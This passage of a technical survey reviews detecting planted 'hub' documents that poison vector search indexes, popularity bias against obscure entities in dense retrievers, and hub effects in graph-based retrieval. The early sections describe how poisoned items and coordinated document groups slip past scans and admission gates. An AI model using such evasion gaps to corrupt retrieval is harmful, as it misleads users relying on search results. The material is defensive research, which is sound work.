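The usual fix is to set a minimum for the denominator. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) defines x as the share of queries that retrieve the item and sets the minimum to one divided by the number of queries. If the median and MAD are both zero, a document retrieved for six queries then gets a z-score of 6, which is much weaker evidence than a z-score of 6 in the example above.

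### Spread and stability

A high count alone doesn't show whether an item appears for unrelated questions. The tool therefore groups the queries into n clusters by meaning and measures how evenly an item's appearances are spread over them:

spread = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln n

Here pⱼ is the share of the item's appearances that come from cluster j. The spread is 0 if all the appearances come from one cluster and 1 if they come equally from every cluster. With ten clusters, an even split between two gives 0.30. In tests by Habler and colleagues, planted hubs had a spread of 0.92 when aimed at all subjects and 0.06 when aimed at one.

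For the 200 most suspicious items, the tool also adds slight random noise to the query vectors and counts again. It treats an item as more suspicious if it keeps its places, since a central item should stay in the results when the queries shift a little. In the test of this feature, the counts of the strongest planted hubs changed by less than 4%, while those of a cruder kind changed by up to 68%. The cruder hubs stood out because their counts were unstable, but the tool's score rises with stability. This probably has little practical effect, because stability has a weight of only 0.2 in the combined score, compared with 1 for the z-score and 0.3 for spread.

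### What the recall figures mean

Habler and colleagues tested the scan on two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs. With an alert budget of 0.2%, meaning that a person reviews 0.2% of the index, the scan flagged ten items, and nine were planted hubs (90% recall). At 0.4%, it flagged 20 items, including all ten planted hubs (100% recall), so half of the alerts were false. In a collection of financial texts with five planted hubs, the top five alerts were all correct.

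On one of the image collections, the count alone found eight hubs at the 0.2% budget, the count plus the spread measure found ten, and the full tool found nine. The tests can't establish which combination is best, because there are so few hubs that each one changes recall by ten percentage points.

A scan that flags 0.2% of a million documents produces 2,000 alerts. If the index held ten planted hubs and the scan caught them all, a reviewer would still have to clear 1,990 false alarms.

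A fixed threshold might reduce that work. Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs, and none had a combined score above 10. Planted hubs in smaller collections had scored between 13 and 17, so the researchers suggest investigating anything above 10. The scan is good evidence that this threshold causes few false alarms, but how many hubs it would catch in an index of that size is unknown, because the planted hubs were scored only in much smaller collections.

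Planted items are harder to detect when they make up a larger share of the collection. The AUC, the probability that a random planted item scores higher than a random clean one, was 1.00 on all five collections when planted items made up 2% or less. At 10%, it averaged 0.92 and fell to 0.76 on a collection of computer code, because the planted items shifted the baseline for the z-scores.

### Checking documents on admission

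A planted hub can do harm until the next scan finds it, so Pathak and Sharma test each document before it enters the index. Their gate stores a set of sentinel queries and the similarity score of each query's current tenth-ranked document. A new document that beats a query's stored score would enter that query's top ten. If this would happen for too large a share of the sentinels, the gate holds the document for review.

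The gate was tested on 100,000 passages, mostly about finance and medicine, with 5,571 sentinels. Its threshold was 0.07% of the sentinels, or about four queries, chosen so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it. The gate caught every planted hub that was a vector aimed at many subjects, although the attacker's queries and the sentinels did not overlap. For hubs made of actual text, recall averaged 91% over five runs and was 79% in the worst run.

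On a laptop, the check added 3.1% to the time needed to process a document. The added time depends on the number of sentinels and hardly at all on the size of the index. The gate also held 1.2% of randomly chosen legitimate documents, so a service that adds 10,000 documents a day would have about 120 to review. Pathak and Sharma also keep periodic scans to catch hubs that target queries the sentinels don't cover.

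### Why a legitimate document can look suspicious

The gate's false alarms were concentrated among natural hubs, the 1,000 passages that the test queries retrieved most often. It held 86% of these hubs. It held only 1.1% of the overview passages in the test, such as glossaries, since covering a general subject doesn't by itself bring a document into many top-ten lists.

Some natural hubs, such as the official register of accessible hotels, are relevant to the questions that retrieve them, but they could still have a high count, a wide spread and stable results. None of these measures compares the text with the question, so a reviewer has to make that comparison. Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content, and Pathak and Sharma recommend checking where the document came from.

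However, trust in sources can't replace the gate. Blocking every document from an untrusted source would keep the false alarm rate at 1% only if 99% of legitimate documents came from trusted sources.

### Hubs aimed at one subject

An attacker may target only one subject, such as medical advice. Zhang and colleagues planted images aimed at captions that contained a particular word. On average, each image ranked first for 29% of those captions but only 0.2% of all captions. That 0.2% is about 50 captions, half as many as for the most common natural hub, so a planted image would not stand out in a count over all queries.

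Corrections for natural hubs can also fail against planted ones. Querybank normalisation lowers the scores of items that are similar to many typical queries. It reduced the share of captions for which general planted hubs ranked first from 85% to zero. But hubs aimed at a group of captions with related meanings still ranked first for 95% of those captions, down from 100%. The correction also has no effect on a new item until the operator has compared it with the query bank.

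Cisco's tool can scan with queries from one subject at a time. Habler and colleagues tested this on ten planted hubs, each aimed at one subject, in an index that also contained 15 harmless general hubs. A scan over all subjects put none of the planted hubs among its top ten alerts, because harmless hubs filled all ten places. Scans within the target subject found every planted hub. The general scan had an AUC of 0.995, so only about 0.5% of the other items outscored a typical planted hub. In an index of 5,000 items that is 25, so reviewing somewhat more alerts would probably have found most of the planted hubs.

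Pathak and Sharma, by contrast, added separate thresholds for each topic to their gate and found no reliable benefit with any of five embedding models. The per-topic thresholds caught 85% of the hubs made of text on average, compared with 91% for the single threshold.

They attribute this to text embeddings leaning in a shared direction, so an item close to one subject's queries is also fairly close to many other queries. Planted hubs that appeared for 25% of their target subject's queries also appeared for 1.1% of all queries, about 15 times the gate's threshold.

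The two findings are compatible. Cisco's test allowed a fixed number of alerts, and harmless hubs used them up. The gate holds every document above its threshold, so one alert doesn't displace another. Scans by subject are therefore most useful when reviewers have time for only a short list.

In COVID-19 research, a small and isolated subject with only 50 queries, an effective hub could pass the gate with either a single threshold or per-topic thresholds. The per-topic thresholds did worse because ordinary documents on the subject already appear for a large share of its queries.

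### When no single document is a hub

An attacker can also avoid using hubs. A follow-up paper, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026), shows that several documents can together take over the results for one question even though none of them appears for many queries. Pathak and Sharma's gate lets these documents in because it examines each one separately.

Examining the documents as a group didn't solve the problem. A classifier trained on everything the system can measure at admission caught only 4.2% of these attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. At admission, a planted group looks the same as a legitimate upload on a niche subject.

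Once people start to search, many different queries retrieve a legitimate new group of documents, but hardly any beyond the attacker's target retrieve a planted group. A monitor that recorded which queries retrieved recently added documents caught all 300 attacks in the test, again with 1% false alarms. Pathak and Sharma expect the monitor to be less reliable when the target is a popular question, and they leave attackers who adapt to it for later work.

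## Testing whether a retriever misses lesser-known entities

A retriever can also favour popular items by failing to find obscure ones. An entity is anything with its own name, such as a hotel chain or a family guesthouse in Graz, and a retriever may find the right page more reliably for the chain than for the guesthouse. Testing for this requires questions with known right answers about both famous and obscure entities. Counting anti-hubs, the pages that no test query retrieves, isn't enough, because those pages may not be the right answer to any of the queries.

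### The gap on simple questions

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built such a test from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021). For each of 24 relations, they wrote a question template, such as "Where was [E] born?", and filled it with up to 1,000 entities. They used the resulting dataset, EntityQuestions, to compare BM25 with DPR, an early dense retriever (one that compares embeddings).

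On Natural Questions, the source of DPR's training questions, DPR found an answer in its top 20 passages for 80.1% of questions, compared with 64.4% for BM25. On EntityQuestions, BM25 did better, finding an answer for 72.0% of questions, compared with 49.7% for DPR. Questions about birthplaces had one of the widest gaps, with 25.4% for DPR and 75.3% for BM25.

To test whether an entity's fame affected retrieval accuracy, the researchers ranked entities by the number of Wikipedia links to them and divided the ranking into eight bands with about the same total number of links. The top band therefore held a few very famous entities, and the bottom band held many obscure ones. DPR did well on the most famous entities, but its accuracy fell quickly on less famous ones. BM25's accuracy varied less.

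### When two entities share a name

Word matching has its own difficulty with obscure entities, so BM25 is not a neutral baseline here. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) collected sets of entities that share a name and wrote questions that each fit only one of them. For example, a question about which instrument Abe Lincoln plays is about a trombonist, not the president. They counted the entity with the most Wikipedia page views in each set as the famous one.

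The table gives their results for questions about people. TF-IDF is an older word-matching method related to BM25. BLINK and Bootleg first work out which entity a name refers to.

| | Right page ranked first: famous | Right page ranked first: lesser-known | Namesake ranked above it: famous | Namesake ranked above it: lesser-known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
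| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

All four retrievers did worse on the lesser-known person. TF-IDF confused namesakes far more often than DPR did, perhaps because pages about a famous person repeat the name more. A test that uses BM25 for comparison should therefore report results for shared names separately, or a dense retriever's bias could look smaller than it is.

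### How training data can cause the gap

Developers train a dense retriever on pairs of questions and passages. Each training step moves a question's vector closer to that of the right passage and further from those of some wrong ones. A famous entity appears in many pairs, so the model learns from many examples to distinguish passages about it from similar ones. A little-known entity, such as a guesthouse in Graz, probably appears in none. Consistent with this, the dense retriever DPR generally did better on entities from its own training questions than on randomly chosen ones.

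Provatorova, Bhargav and colleagues point out in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* that data sets for matching names to entities come from convenient sources such as news and tweets, where common entities dominate. A model can therefore raise its score on such data just by learning which entity a name usually means.

A model can find an obscure entity that didn't appear in its training. Sciavolino and colleagues retrained DPR on birthplace questions about people whose names shared no words with those in the test. Its accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, nearly level with BM25. DPR had done poorly before because it lacked training on that type of question.

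Most of the improvement came from changing how DPR embeds passages. Retraining only that part gave 72.8%, while retraining only the part that embeds questions gave 45.4%. Before retraining, the birthplace passages were tightly clustered, which made it hard to tell one person's from another's. Retraining also lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

An operator should test each common type of question separately. A retriever could find famous and obscure hotels equally well when users ask for an address, but miss the obscure ones when users ask about step-free rooms.

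### The Retrieval Probability Score

EntityQuestions needs a written template for every relation. *With Argus Eyes* describes a method that needs none, because it uses entities themselves as queries.

It starts with a random sample of Wikidata entities that have an English Wikipedia page, and represents each by the page's first paragraph. For a target entity, such as a church called St. Martin's, it looks up the entities that Wikidata links to it, such as Romanesque architecture. The paragraph about Romanesque architecture becomes a query that ought to find the church. The church then competes with 799 randomly chosen entities that have no direct link to Romanesque architecture, and it scores a hit if it ranks in the top k. The Retrieval Probability Score is the share of related queries that produce a hit:

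RPS_k = number of hits / number of related queries

Suppose a church ranks in the top 50 of 800 for three of its ten related queries, giving it a score of 0.3. A random ranking would place it in the top 50 for 6.25% of queries (50/800), so three or more hits in ten would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Scores based on few queries are much less reliable. An entity with two related queries can score only 0, 0.5 or 1, and would get at least one hit by chance 12% of the time.

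The table shows results for eight retrievers with k = 50. The last column is the correlation between the actual score and a prediction made from the entity's embedding alone.

| Retriever | Average score | Entities scoring below 0.33 | Correlation with predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.23 | 75% | 0.66 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.25 | 73% | 0.68 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.26 | 72% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.28 | 68% | 0.78 |
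| GritLM-7B | 0.28 | 67% | 0.75 |
| Reason-Embed | 0.29 | 66% | 0.76 |
| Jina-v3 | 0.34 | 55% | 0.67 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 0.50 | 27% | 0.78 |

The averages come from the average error of a dummy predictor that always outputs zero, which equals the average score. A chart in the same paper shows about 0.11 for Contriever instead of 0.23, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The predictions let an operator flag risky entities before building the index. *With Argus Eyes* also reports that they put 65% to 80% of entities in the right band of low, middle or high scores. For Contriever, the predictor's accuracy was 79.5%, only slightly better than the 75% from labeling every entity "low". The correlations are better evidence that the embedding contains information about the score.

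### What adding descriptions achieves

The remedy, called ARGUS, finds the named entities in each document and predicts their scores. For every entity with a predicted score below 0.3, it looks up two Wikipedia introductions. It then either adds copies of the document with an introduction appended or has a language model write one copy with short descriptions inserted. The original document stays in the index.

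Appending text raised nDCG@5 by an average of 3.4 points and nDCG@10 by 4.5 across the eight retrievers and three benchmarks. nDCG@k runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first k results. The gains were largest on ImpliRet, a test in which the documents only imply the facts needed to answer a query, and smallest on RAR-b, a set of reasoning tasks. The language-model version produced smaller gains on average but needed only one extra copy per document.

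Adding a description might help any document, so these gains don't show that low scores caused the failures. To check this, the researchers also added descriptions for all entities and for a random selection of entities. With BGE-M3 on ImpliRet, the baseline was 21.1, and it rose to 23.1 with descriptions for random entities, 31.4 for all entities, and 36.2 for low-scoring entities. Describing every entity achieved about two thirds of the gain from describing only the low-scoring ones.

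The advantage over a random selection is also hard to explain in some cases. For BGE-M3 on another benchmark, BRIGHT, 95% of the entities fell below the threshold, so a random selection of the same size would contain almost the same entities. Yet on the three BRIGHT subjects in this comparison, the random selection gained 1.1 points and the low-scoring selection gained 3.5.

A more direct check compared the relevant documents a retriever had found with those it had missed, using the score of each document's best-scoring entity. With k = 10, the average score was higher for the found documents in 20 of 30 comparisons and higher for the missed documents in the other ten. The score therefore seems to capture part of what makes a document hard to find, but not reliably.

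### Does a low score mean an obscure entity?

*With Argus Eyes* reports no measure of popularity, so its results can't show whether retrievers miss lesser-known entities. An entity could score low because it is obscure, or just because of where its paragraph lies in the embedding space.

The method could even give famous entities lower scores, because Wikidata tends to record more links for them, some to things only loosely related. A guesthouse might have one link, to its village, and score 1 if the retriever finds it. A famous hotel might have links to its architect, its owners and several films, and the retriever might miss half of them. The hotel's lower score wouldn't measure how easily users could find it, because users don't search for a hotel by entering a paragraph about its architect.

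An auditor could easily add the missing check by comparing each entity's score with its page views, among entities of the same type that have a similar number of links and similar paragraph lengths. If the less-viewed entities still scored lower, popularity would be the more likely explanation.

The top 50 of 800 is also an easy target, with one place for every 16 candidates. The top ten in an index of a million chunks has one for every 100,000. The score is therefore better suited to comparing entities or retrievers than to estimating how often a real system will miss something.

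### Expected answers

A retriever may also do better on famous entities because it learned the answer in training. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight retrievers with pairs of one-sentence passages. For a question about the citizenship of Mukul Roy, an Indian politician, one passage gave India and the other Bulgaria. Both matched the question's subject and relation, so a retriever that used only the question would score them about equally.

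Dense retrievers are built on language models, which can predict a missing word. The researchers used this ability to measure how much more strongly each model expected one answer than the other:

x = log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each word after a prompt such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of". The test used 1,000 pairs for each retriever, drawn only from cases in which the model rated the true answer as more likely than the alternative. DPR scored the passage with the more likely answer higher in 62.5% of pairs, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 94.6%. That passage's advantage tended to grow with how strongly the model favored its answer, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52.

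In a harder test, the expected answer appeared in a passage about something else, such as "Mukul Roy died in India". DPR still ranked this passage above the one about Bulgarian citizenship in 36.6% of pairs, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 65.0%.

Preferring India is acceptable in itself because India is a correct answer. The bias does harm when a question has several correct answers or when a fact has changed. Avigad and colleagues therefore also tested retrievers with real passages and questions that had several correct answers, and every retriever favoured the answers its model had already learned.

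If a retriever finds a film star's birthplace more often than a village doctor's, it may represent the star's name better, or it may already associate the star with the right town and favor passages that mention it. These explanations are easily confused because models tend to have learned more about famous entities. Asking about two people born in the same town doesn't separate the explanations, because the model may have learned the birthplace of only one of them. A cleaner test uses made-up passages that give both people a birthplace the model doesn't already associate with them.

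### Short, early and literal matches

The form of a passage matters as well. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, wrote pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared their scores over 250 questions. Retrievers gave higher scores to a document when

- it was shorter
- the answer came near the beginning
- it used the same form of a name as the question, such as "US" and not "United States"
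- it repeated the name.

A further test combined several of these preferences. One document repeated the entity's name and gave some information about it, but did not contain the answer. The other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers chose the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. ReasonIR-8B did best, and it also had by far the highest Retrieval Probability Score, so a high score does not prevent this kind of error. Real documents are rarely this extreme, so the test shows how strong the preferences can be but doesn't measure how often they decide a search.

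These preferences could create a popularity gap or hide one. A long article about a famous hotel may mention the step-free entrance in its twelfth paragraph, while a guesthouse's page has only three sentences. The preference for short passages would help the guesthouse. But many pages about the famous hotel repeat its name, which helps the hotel. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier research that found preferences for formal writing and for text that a language model predicts well. Pages about famous entities may differ from other pages in these respects too.

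### Crowding by popular subjects

A large amount of text about similar, more popular subjects could also push obscure material out of the results. Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, model this with a search for a film noir in an index that contains a growing number of ordinary crime films with similar plots.

The model is simple. The system passes on a shortlist of L documents. Each of the N crime films has a small probability p of lying closer to the query than the right film does, so the expected number of closer films is Λ = Np. If the films are scattered independently, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, and the right film makes the shortlist only if fewer than L are closer:

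P(found) = Σ e^(−Λ) Λ^j / j!, summed over j from 0 to L − 1

Let L be 10 and p be 1 in 10,000. With 50,000 crime films, Λ is 5 and the chance of finding the film noir is 97%. With 100,000 it is 46%, and with 200,000 it is 0.5%. The chance drops sharply around N = L/p, which is 100,000 here. Doubling the length of the shortlist doubles the number of crime films at which this drop occurs.

The mathematics follows from the assumptions, but it applies to any query with one right document, so someone looking for a particular crime film would face the same competition. Ashrafi and Roth argue that users with popular needs suffer less because the wrong documents they get are mostly on the right subject. That is plausible if the user wants any crime film, but not if they need a particular fact.

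One experiment started with a small fixed group of items and added more and more similar ones. The table shows how often the top result was still right.

| Small group | Added items | Top result right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs of duplicate questions from Quora | about 200,000 | under 60% |
| 50 film noir plots | about 2,000 | under 20% |
| 100 posts about Mac hardware | about 15,000 | about 20% |
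| 50 pictures of otters | about 12,000 | under 30% |

The results fit the model, but ordinary growth of the index would also produce a decline. The film noir figure starts near 100% because the index at first holds little besides film noir. *With Argus Eyes* cites earlier research which found that dense retrievers return more false matches as an index grows, and that the number rises faster than it does for word-based retrievers. The results cover only the small groups, so showing that retrieval declines *more* for obscure subjects would require the same measurements for queries about the popular subject.

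Accuracy also fell much sooner than in their basic simulation. They attribute this to clustering, because accuracy collapsed at about 5,000 documents in a clustered simulation and at about 200,000 in an unclustered one. But each document in the clustered simulation was also, on average, about 70 times as likely to be closer to the query than the right one, which alone could explain the earlier collapse.

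The theory also predicts that a retriever that keeps learning from users will eventually devote no space to needs below a certain frequency. The evidence is a simulation with 50 film noir plots and 500 crime plots, in which 98% of the queries were about crime. The top result for film noir queries was correct more than 80% of the time for about 1,500 steps, but less than 10% of the time within another 500. The simulated updates only pulled documents towards queries, whereas normal training also pushes wrong documents away, so a real retriever may not collapse like this.

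### Designing the test

The results for DPR are five years old, so a current retriever needs its own test. The first step is to choose a measure of popularity from outside the retriever, such as page views or how often users search for a name. Sorting entities into about five popularity bands shows whether accuracy falls steadily as entities become less popular or drops only for the most obscure ones. A comparison of two groups would miss this difference.

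Each popularity band should get the same questions about the same type of entity, and the index must contain a passage that answers each question. It helps to run the test twice, first with the real passages, to measure what users experience, and then with rewritten ones. The rewritten passages should be of equal length, put the name and the answer in the same positions, and give an answer the model wouldn't predict. A performance gap between bands that appears only in the first run probably comes from the way people write about obscure entities, and better pages could reduce it. If the gap persists in the second run, the retriever itself handles the names differently.

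The test should also run BM25 on the same questions for comparison. Suppose a dense retriever finds the right passage for 90% of famous hotels and 60% of obscure ones, while BM25 finds it for 80% and 74%. The dense retriever's gap is 30 points and BM25's is 6, so 24 points are specific to the dense retriever. If both had a gap of 30 points, the obscure hotels' pages would probably just be harder to match. Hotels that share a name belong in a separate group because of what Chen and colleagues found.

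The auditor should repeat the count at several values of k, such as 1, 5, 20 and 100. If the gap is wide at 5 but nearly gone at 100, the retriever is finding the right passages but ranking them too low, and a second model that re-ranks a longer list might recover them. If the gap remains at 100, fixing it requires changing the retriever or the documents, or using a hybrid search that adds BM25's results. To test for crowding, the auditor can add documents about popular subjects and see whether accuracy falls faster for obscure entities than for famous ones.

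Small samples can mislead. With 100 questions per band and an accuracy of about 70%, the difference between two bands has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 questions per band, the margin is about 4 points. Several questions about one hotel are not independent evidence, so adding hotels is better than adding questions about the same ones.

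## Keeping high-degree entities from diverting graph search

Some questions need facts from several documents, and the last document may have little in common with the question. Someone might ask which architect designed the offices of the association that lists accessible hotels in Graz. The page naming the architect may not mention hotels, so a retriever that compares each page with the question could miss it. A graph search can reach it by following links from the association to its building and then to the architect. But other links lead to high-degree entities such as Graz and Austria, and from those the search can reach almost any other entity.

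### How the search spreads

HippoRAG 2 is a graph retriever that several newer systems extend. As Lau, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026), a language model extracts facts from the passages as triples, such as (Marie Curie, doctoral advisor, Gabriel Lippmann). Every entity and every passage becomes a node in the graph. Links connect the two entities in each triple, entities with very similar names, and each passage to the entities it mentions.

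When a question arrives, the system finds the triples closest to it in meaning, and a language model discards the unhelpful ones. The entities in the remaining triples become the seeds. The system then runs personalised PageRank, which calculates where a random walk that keeps returning to the seeds would tend to be:

v⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − d) e + d v⁽ᵏ⁾ M

- v⁽ᵏ⁾ lists the probability of being at each node after k steps.
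- e lists the starting probabilities, which are positive for seeds and zero elsewhere.
- M holds the transition probabilities. The entry for a move from node i to node j is the weight of that link divided by the total weight of all links leaving i.
- d is the chance of following a link at each step. Otherwise, the walk jumps back to a seed.

The system repeats the update until the probabilities settle, then returns the passages with the highest values. Lau and colleagues set d to 0.5, so the walk follows one link on average between jumps. At 0.85, which *LinearRAG* (2025) gives as the typical value, the walk follows an average of 5.7 links and can move much further between jumps.

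### Why a hub collects probability

Suppose a seed S links to B, X and Y. All three link back to S and to a hub H, but only B also links to T, the entity needed to answer the question. The walk starts at S and follows each available link with equal probability, without jumping back.

After one step, B, X and Y each hold 1/3 of the probability. B then sends a third of its share to each of S, H and T, while X and Y each send half of theirs to S and half to H. After two steps, H holds 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 4/9 and T holds 1/9. H has four times as much probability as T, although the question is unrelated to H.

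Jumping back to the seed hardly changes this ratio. If all the links run both ways and d is 0.5, the probabilities settle at 7.4% for H and 2.0% for T. The jumps keep most of the probability near S, but H still receives probability from three neighbours and T from only one. A real hub may have thousands of neighbours, and it spreads the probability it receives over thousands of entities and passages, most of them irrelevant.

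### What CatRAG changes

Lau and colleagues built CatRAG to correct two faults in HippoRAG 2: hubs such as "Nobel Prize" and "French" absorb probability, and the link weights are the same for every question. Their example is "Which university did Marie Curie's doctoral advisor attend?" The search needs to go from Marie Curie to Gabriel Lippmann and then to the École Normale Supérieure. If the link from Marie Curie to radioactivity has more weight than the link to Lippmann, much of the probability goes to radioactivity at the first step. This would happen even if radioactivity had few other links, so correcting for hubs would not necessarily fix it.

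CatRAG makes three changes:

- It adds the entities named in the question as weak extra seeds, with less weight for those that appear in many passages.
- It has a language model rate the links from up to five seeds, with up to 15 links each, for their usefulness to the question. A low rating multiplies a link's weight by zero and the highest rating multiplies it by five.
- It multiplies the weight of a link from a seed to a passage by 3.5 if the passage contains one of the triples selected for the question.

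In the small case, suppose the language model gives the links from S to X and Y a low rating. The walk must then go to B, and after two steps it is at H with probability 1/3 and at T with probability 1/3. The hub is no longer more likely than the target, but it is still as likely, because CatRAG rates only links that leave a seed, and B is not a seed.

### Finding some of the evidence or all of it

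Lau and colleagues tested CatRAG on 1,000 questions or claims from each of four benchmarks that require facts from several passages. Recall@5 is the share of the needed passages that appear in the top five. Full-chain retrieval is the percentage of questions with *all* the needed passages in the top five, and joint success is the percentage that also get a correct answer. The table shows the change from HippoRAG 2 to CatRAG, in percent.

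| | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@5 | 61.4 → 64.9 | 85.9 → 87.0 | 87.1 → 89.5 | 71.2 → 76.8 |
| Full-chain retrieval | 30.5 → 34.6 | 66.1 → 67.6 | 75.5 → 80.4 | 34.8 → 42.5 |
| Joint success | 21.5 → 24.3 | 53.0 → 55.0 | 53.4 → 56.8 | 26.2 → 31.1 |

If a question needs four passages and the system finds three, recall is 75% but the chain is incomplete. On HoVer, where systems judge whether a claim is true, CatRAG answered correctly 69.0% of the time, but its joint success, which requires both a correct answer and all the evidence, was only 31.1%. More than half of its correct answers therefore lacked some of the evidence, and many may have been guesses.

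Lau and colleagues emphasize that full-chain retrieval improved more than recall, but this largely follows from how the two measures are calculated. HotpotQA questions need two passages, so if a system found each one independently, the chance of finding both would be the square of the recall. That gives 75.9% for HippoRAG 2 and 80.1% for CatRAG, almost exactly the measured full-chain rates. The larger gain matters to users, but it doesn't show that CatRAG is especially good at completing chains.

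HippoRAG 2 already did much better than an ordinary search with the same embedding model, which found the full chain for 41.6% of questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22.1% on HoVer. Hubs limit graph search, but it still outperforms ordinary search on such questions.

### How much of the gain comes from fewer hubs

Lau and colleagues measured reliance on hubs in two ways, using 100 MuSiQue questions. The first takes the ten highest-ranked entities for a question and averages their strength, the total weight of their links:

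reliance = Σ p(v) × strength(v)

Here p(v) is the entity's share of the probability held by those ten. The average fell from 837.0 with HippoRAG 2 to 761.7 with CatRAG. The second measure, the share of probability on the strongest 1% of nodes, fell from 45.7% to 42.5%.

They conclude that this shift explains the better retrieval, but the evidence is weak. The shift is small, and they measured it on MuSiQue, whereas the largest gains were on HoVer. They also don't report whether CatRAG found more passages for the same questions in which hubs lost probability.

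Tests that removed CatRAG's changes one at a time suggest other causes for its gains. On HoVer, CatRAG's recall was 5.6 points higher than HippoRAG 2's. Recall fell by 3.2 points without the extra seeds, 1.8 without the link ratings and 0.2 without the passage boost. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, removing the passage boost raised recall from 87.0% to 88.4%. Extra seeds would help any search that started in the wrong place, whether or not the graph had hubs. The link ratings favor relevant links of every kind, including links to a relevant hub.

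A search can also improve a lot without an explicit penalty for hubs. In *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs* (Glybovets and Makarov, 2026), the search spreads a score from the seeds to their neighbours and multiplies it at each step by the similarity between the neighbour's description and the question. Replacing that similarity with 1 lowered the answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 41.7 to 34.3 on MuSiQue and from 55.0 to 51.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The similarity term also blocks hubs that don't fit the question, so this result doesn't separate the effect of blocking hubs from that of favouring relevant entities either. A cleaner test would reduce the weights of links into hubs and leave the seeds and all other weights unchanged.

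### Averaging instead of adding

PageRank favours hubs because it adds up the scores a node receives from its neighbours. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphER*, compare it with a method that averages the neighbours' scores. Suppose a hub has 100 neighbours with scores of 0.1, a useful passage has two with scores of 0.8, and every neighbour splits its score equally among five links. In one step, PageRank sends the hub 100 × 0.1 / 5 = 2 and the useful passage 2 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.32. The averages are 0.1 for the hub and 0.8 for the useful passage, so averaging ranks the passage higher. The averaging method also never lets an item's score fall below its original search score.

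Miao and colleagues applied both methods to the same graphs, each built from up to 200 search results for one query. They counted how often all the needed items reached the top ten. Averaging improved on the original search in all 18 combinations of data set and retriever, while PageRank did so in 12. When PageRank failed, hubs almost always ranked first, whether or not they were relevant.

This is better evidence of harm from hubs than the CatRAG results, because only the ranking method changed. But PageRank sometimes did better than averaging. In one test on Bird, a set of questions about databases, the success rate for questions that need several tables rose from 70.4% to 72.8% with averaging and to 78.2% with PageRank. A table linked to many others may often be one that the question needs.

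### Penalties based on degree

A simpler remedy keeps the search method and lowers the score of any entity with many links. Coll Tejeda, García López and Barcelona-Pons (2026), in *LiteRAG*, expand outwards from the seeds and keep a neighbour only if its score is high enough. The score is its similarity to the question, reduced for distance from the seeds and multiplied by a hub penalty:

penalty = 1 / (1 + δω log(1 + degree))

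The constant δ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor ω is 1 when a step leads to a different community (a cluster of closely linked nodes) and can be lower when the step stays within the same one. If δ and ω are both 1 and the logarithm is natural, an entity with ten links keeps 29% of its score and one with 10,000 links keeps 10%. Having a thousand times as many links therefore lowers the score only by a factor of about three, so the search can still select a highly relevant hub.

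On 32 multi-hop questions, removing the penalty lowered answer quality from 0.798 to 0.789, but that difference is too small to mean much with so few questions. Removing it also increased the text sent to the language model from 2,291 to 4,522 tokens, so the penalty's clearest benefit was a shorter prompt.

In *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG*, Khrouf, Fillastre and Correia (2026) penalize common entities much more sharply. They use a hypergraph, in which one link can join several entities, such as an aircraft, a date and two cities in the same fact. Before running PageRank, they divide each entity's similarity to the question by the number of passages that mention it. An entity with a similarity of 0.9 that appears in 500 passages gets 0.0018, while one with a similarity of 0.5 that appears in two gets 0.25. Austria could therefore get almost no starting weight even when the question is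 about Austria. A second formula partly offsets this by raising the score of entities that appear in several of the facts retrieved for the question.

Adding PageRank with these starting scores to an existing hypergraph system raised its recall from 0.39 to 0.55 on fiction and from 0.67 to 0.73 on computer science textbooks. On merger contracts, recall rose from 0.13 to 0.19, still well below HippoRAG 2's 0.35. Khrouf and colleagues attribute the low figure to contracts that repeat the same wording. Since they added the penalty and PageRank together, the results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

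It also matters where a penalty applies. *MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes nodes for types such as "Person", which can have links to thousands of entities, and divides each type node's starting weight by log(degree + 1). This prevents the search from starting with too much weight on "Person", but the walk can still reach that node later by following links. Removing only this penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 69.40% to 67.22%. This result provides little evidence about entity hubs such as Austria, because the penalty covers only types.

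A penalty can also use a node's centrality in the embedding space instead of its number of links. *Geometric Gain Graph* (2026) multiplies the weight of each link to a node by exp(−βρ), where ρ is the node's average similarity to all nodes and β sets the strength of the penalty. This penalizes the kind of hub found in a vector index, so it could miss an entity with many links but a distinctive description.

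### Hubs within one question

An entity can be rare in the whole graph but a hub among the results for one question. For example, nearly every sentence retrieved in a search for hotels in Graz may mention Graz, so a link based on that name is weak evidence that two sentences belong together.

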